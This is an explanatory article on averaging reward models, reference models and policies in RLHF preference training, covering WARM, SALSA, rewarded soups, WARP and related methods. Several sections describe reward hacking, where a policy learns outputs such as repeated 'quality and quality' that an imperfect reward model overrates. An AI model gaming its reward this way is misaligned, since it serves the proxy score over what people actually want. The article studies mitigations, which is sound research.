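Developers can average three kinds of model in preference training: the reward models that score responses, the reference models that restrain training, and the trained language models. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 found gains from averaging each kind, but few of them separate the effect of averaging from that of extra training runs. Most of these methods use equal coefficients. Unequal coefficients usually reflect how much a user values each goal, not how probable each model is.

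### The reward and the penalty

Preference training usually follows instruction tuning. People, or a language model standing in for them, compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give each response a score r. Its loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

If the two scores are 2 and 1, the reward model gives the actual preference a probability of 0.73, for a loss of 0.31. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model generates responses, and the training program adjusts its parameters to increase

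expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The policy is the model in training, and the reference is normally the instruction-tuned model it started from. The KL term grows as their predictions diverge, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is weak, the policy often learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, give the example of a response that degenerates into repeating "quality and quality". Their reward model scored it 7.1, while a larger reward model that they treated as the ground truth scored it −0.9.

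### Averaging reward models

One defense is a better reward model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, build one as follows:

1. Take the instruction-tuned model and add a final layer that outputs a score. Train this layer first.
2. Fine-tune several copies on the same comparisons, with different data orders and slightly different settings. The copies can also start from different checkpoints of the instruction-tuning run.
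3. Average their parameters equally.

Ramé and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, supplied the comparisons and later judged the policies. The best policy was trained with an average of six reward models. PaLM-L preferred its summaries 79.4% of the time to those of a policy trained with the best single reward model. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage, because PaLM-L had also picked the winning policy from many, but policies trained with averaged reward models did better over a wide range of training steps. Averaging ten reward models delayed reward hacking but did not raise peak performance. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the four additional models were too inaccurate, so it matters which models are averaged, as it does in other model soups.

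Policies trained with an ensemble of two reward models hacked the reward earlier than policies trained with an average of two, and received lower scores from a separate, larger reward model. This is surprising because averages and ensembles had almost the same accuracy on unfamiliar summaries, with all the plotted accuracies differing by less than one percentage point.

Ramé and colleagues' explanation is that averaging suppresses whatever only some runs have learned. Suppose a reward model needs one part to detect a feature of a summary and another to use it, and only one of two runs has learned both. An ensemble of the two keeps half of the feature's influence, but averaging their parameters halves both parts, leaving a quarter. With many runs, a feature that each run learns with probability p has influence p in the ensemble and p² in the average. At p = 0.9, averaging lowers the influence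 only to 0.81, but at p = 0.2 it lowers it to 0.04.

To test this, they swapped the labels of 25% of the training comparisons. The averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries, again by less than a point. The p² formula assumes that features do not overlap, a considerable simplification. The formula also implies that averaging cannot remove a bias that every run learns, such as a preference for long summaries.

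### Penalizing uncertain rewards

Like other averaged models, an averaged reward model does not show where the models it combines disagree. This matters because preference training favors responses with high scores, and uncertain scores are more likely to be high by mistake.

Yang and colleagues keep the posterior's spread in order to correct for this. They train a reward model with a low-rank adapter, then place a Gaussian around the finished adapter parameters using the Laplace approximation, as Fisher merging does. A linear approximation turns the uncertainty about parameters into a variance Λ for each response's reward. The variance is high when the score depends strongly on parameters that the data have not determined well. The penalized reward is

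r − k√Λ or r − kΛ

where k sets the size of the penalty. Suppose response A has a reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and response B has 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The posterior mean alone favors B. With k = 1 and the first formula, A scores 1.8 and B scores 1.5.

In the experiment, a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled the comparisons used to train a reward model with 70 million parameters. A language model then generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the small reward model picked the best of n responses. As n grew, the small model's scores for the chosen responses kept rising, but beyond a certain point the large model's scores for them fell. Both penalties reduced this problem considerably, the variance-based one perhaps slightly more. An ordinary ensemble also clearly beat the single unpenalized model. The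 experiment tested choosing among responses, not reinforcement learning, so its results are not directly comparable with WARM's.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses a similar set-up. According to Yang and colleagues, it found that taking the mean of an ensemble's scores, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement each helped. An averaged model gives only one score, so it can't be used for the last two methods. This may matter little, since Ramé and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that a simple mean often does about as well as rules that use uncertainty.

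### An averaged reference model

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, change the reference instead of the reward. They instruction-tune the same pretrained model twice with different random seeds and average the two results equally. The policy starts from one of the two, but the penalty now measures its distance from their average:

expected reward − β × KL(policy, average of the two models)

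The average was a better model to stay close to during preference training. Before any such training, Chegini and colleagues measured the mean reward at points on the line between the two models being averaged, and it was highest near the midpoint. With three models, rewards were higher inside the triangle between them than outside it.

They then compared SALSA with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, which used the ordinary reference. GPT-4-Turbo judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that SALSA won, so 50 means no difference.

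| Test | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 52.5 | 51.9 | 57.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 54.0 | 54.4 | 53.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.8 | 52.4 | 50.7 |

SALSA beat PPO in all nine comparisons, by 3 points on average. Each comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the standard error is about 4 points on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with two rounds each, and about 2 points on Arena-Hard, which has 500 questions. PPO was also a modest baseline, often doing no better than the instruction-tuned model on these two tests. Part of SALSA's advantage may come simply from a penalty that pulls the policy towards a model with higher rewards.

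### Policies trained for different goals

In WARM and SALSA, all the ingredients pursue the same goal. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, average policies with different goals:

1. Train one policy for each reward, all from the same starting model.
2. Average their parameters with coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which sum to one.
3. Choose the coefficients to suit the user, with no further training.

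The usual alternative to averaging is to combine the rewards before training, which requires a separate run for each trade-off. With two rewards and eleven trade-offs, this takes eleven runs instead of two.

Rame and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA-7B to summarize news, one with a reward for completeness and the other with a reward for factual accuracy. They then averaged the two models' weights, varying the mixing weight λ from 0 to 1. The averaged models' scores formed a curve of trade-offs better than the straight line between the two original models' scores, and about as good as the curve from separate training runs on combined rewards. They measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better. For news, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for separate runs. For Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186.

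A user's priorities still need translating into coefficients. Suppose each reward falls off as −½h_k(θ − θ_k)² around its own policy θ_k, and the user gives the first reward a weight of μ and the second 1 − μ. As in Fisher merging, the best averaging coefficient for the first policy then depends on the curvatures:

λ = μh₁ / (μh₁ + (1 − μ)h₂)

If the two curvatures are equal, λ equals μ. If h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 1, a user who values both goals equally should get λ = 0.8, because reward falls faster when moving away from the first policy than from the second. Rame and colleagues prove that a suitable λ exists for every μ, provided the averaged models include all the best trade-offs. They suggest either setting λ equal to μ or choosing it on validation examples.

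*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes Bone Soups, a later method from 2025 that trains each policy on a mixture of rewards and converts the user's priorities into coefficients instead of using them directly. The merged models can reach trade-offs beyond those of the individual policies. The method in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) merges policies every 40 steps of a 160-step training run. On Reddit summaries, the paper reports better results than either a rewarded soup or training on combined rewards. The scores came from three reward models and an automatic measure of overlap with reference summaries, so they do not show whether people would prefer the summaries.

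### Values are not probabilities

The coefficients in a rewarded soup and the weights in a posterior are both non-negative and sum to one, but they have different meanings. A coefficient of 0.3 for a brevity policy represents how much the user cares about brevity, whereas a posterior weight of 0.3 is the probability that a certain model generated the data.

Suppose 100 people each compare a short summary with a long one, and 60 prefer the short one. Reward model S gives a preference for the short summary a probability of 0.9, and reward model L gives it 0.1. With equal priors, Bayes' rule makes S 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, times as probable as L. Using the posterior probabilities as averaging coefficients would therefore give L almost no weight, even though 40 people preferred the long summary.

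Stacking would give S a weight of 0.625, which reproduces the 60% exactly. That describes the group correctly, but it does not show what a particular user should get. The brevity policy does not help someone who wants long summaries, no matter how many others like it.

It also makes no sense to weight six reward models by user preference if they differ only in seed and settings, because a user has no reason to value one above another. Their coefficients should depend on accuracy and on how much of their error they share.

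Bayes' rule is appropriate when the user's priorities are unknown. Suppose a user's weight on brevity is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the user's choices so far make 0.8 three times as probable as 0.2. The expected weight is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Because the total reward is linear in the weight, the optimal policy for a weight of 0.65 has the highest expected reward. The posterior is over the user's possible priorities, not over the policies.

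### Mixing outputs to fit one user

Priorities have a more exact role when a developer mixes outputs. If y is a complete response, the policy that best balances reward r_k against the KL penalty is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r_k(y)/β)

For a user whose reward is Σ μ_k r_k, with weights that sum to one, the best policy is therefore

π(y) ∝ Π π_k(y)^μ_k

The user's weights become exponents on the policies' probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and two policies give the first one probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. With equal weights, the combined policy gives it 0.62. Averaging parameters approximates this kind of mixture when the policies are close together, which helps explain why rewarded soups work. The formula is not exact for models that mix their predictions one token at a time, because the value of a token depends on what comes after it.

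Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, mix at the level of tokens:

mixed logits = (1 − Σ λ_k) × reference logits + Σ λ_k × logits of policy k

A logistic regression estimates the coefficients λ_k, one per policy, from each user's choices between responses. This needs far less computation than training a new policy. The coefficients represent a user's taste. They can be negative, which steers responses away from a trait, and they do not have to sum to one, so they cannot be posterior probabilities.

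Chow and colleagues tested the method on responses to general instructions, prompts for an image generator and coaching about sleep, using 30, 32 and 15 specialized policies, respectively. For each task, they adapted the method to five new simulated users. The mixtures reached 83%, 88% and 72% of the performance of a policy trained with RLHF for that user alone. The mixtures also beat Personalized Soups, which averages the specialized policies' parameters, even after Chow and colleagues tuned its averaging weights. This suggests that parameter averaging loses some performance when policies differ in purpose, but part of the difference may arise because the mixtures' coefficients are less constrained.

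Performance fell sharply when too few policies remained. The threshold was seven for instructions, five for images and thirteen for coaching. Chow and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the mixture can fall short of a tailored policy. The limit is loose, since it stays above zero even if the specialized policies can represent every user's preferences. The proof assumes that every reward is a linear function of the reference model's internal features. None of the users were real people, so the tests measure how well the method fits a known scoring rule, not how satisfied users would be.

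### Averaging policies in stages

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, return to a single reward and use averaging three times in each round of training:

1. Train two policies from the same starting model, with the prompts in different orders. The reference for each is an exponential moving average of its own parameters.
2. Merge the two policies by spherical interpolation.
3. Move the merged model back towards the starting model, keeping 30% of the change.
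4. Start the next round from the result.

The moving average takes in 1% of the current policy at each step, so it trails the policy by about 100 steps. The penalty therefore discourages abrupt changes but lets the policy move far over time. With a fixed reference, a strong penalty stopped the reward from rising early on, while removing the penalty led to reward hacking within about a thousand steps.

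Spherical interpolation preserves the size of the updates. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two policies' changes from the starting model, with an angle Ω between them, the equal merge adds

(δ₁ + δ₂) / (2 cos(Ω/2))

The angles between the changes were close to 90°, and at 90° the spherical formula gives each change a coefficient of 0.71. These coefficients sum to 1.41, so the merged model lies beyond the plain average, on the line from the starting model through that average. Ramé and colleagues found that the merged model had higher rewards than the plain average and a slightly larger KL divergence. Moving back toward the starting model, keeping 30% of the merged change, reduces each coefficient to 0.21. Keeping 42% of the plain average's change would give the same model, so at this angle the spherical formula only alters the step size.

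"WARP: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies" applied its method to Gemma 7B and compared the model's responses with those of other models. A response judged slightly better scored 0.5, and one judged much better scored 1.5.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Public Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One policy with a moving-average reference | 0.16 | 0.07 |
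| WARP, one round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The moving-average reference alone matched the public model, and merging brought the improvement. But each round takes two training runs, and three rounds took 46,000 steps, about five times a standard single run. The comparison does not show what a single policy could have achieved with the same computation. After three rounds, WARP also beat the public model on all six standard benchmarks, including 66.8% against 55.6% on GSM8K. The public model had its own training recipe, so averaging is not the only possible cause of the difference.

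### Returning part of the way

The step back towards the starting model is useful on its own. Like instruction tuning, RLHF has an alignment tax, and Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested ways to reduce it in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B and then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model generated several responses to every prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

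Lin and colleagues averaged the models from before and after preference training. They compared this with stopping early, penalizing changes to the parameters, using low-rank adapters and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. With every method, preserving other abilities meant a somewhat lower reward. Averaging offered the best trade-off in nearly every case. On two of three kinds of benchmark, it also beat retraining on pretraining text, even when there was four times as much of that text as preference data.

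The best coefficient depended on the layer. Averaging the lowest layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, perhaps because different tasks share the basic features that these layers compute. Lin and colleagues therefore divided the network into groups of layers and chose a coefficient for each group, to seek the highest reward at a given alignment tax. They report better trade-offs than with a single coefficient for both Mistral-7B and OpenLLaMA-3B.
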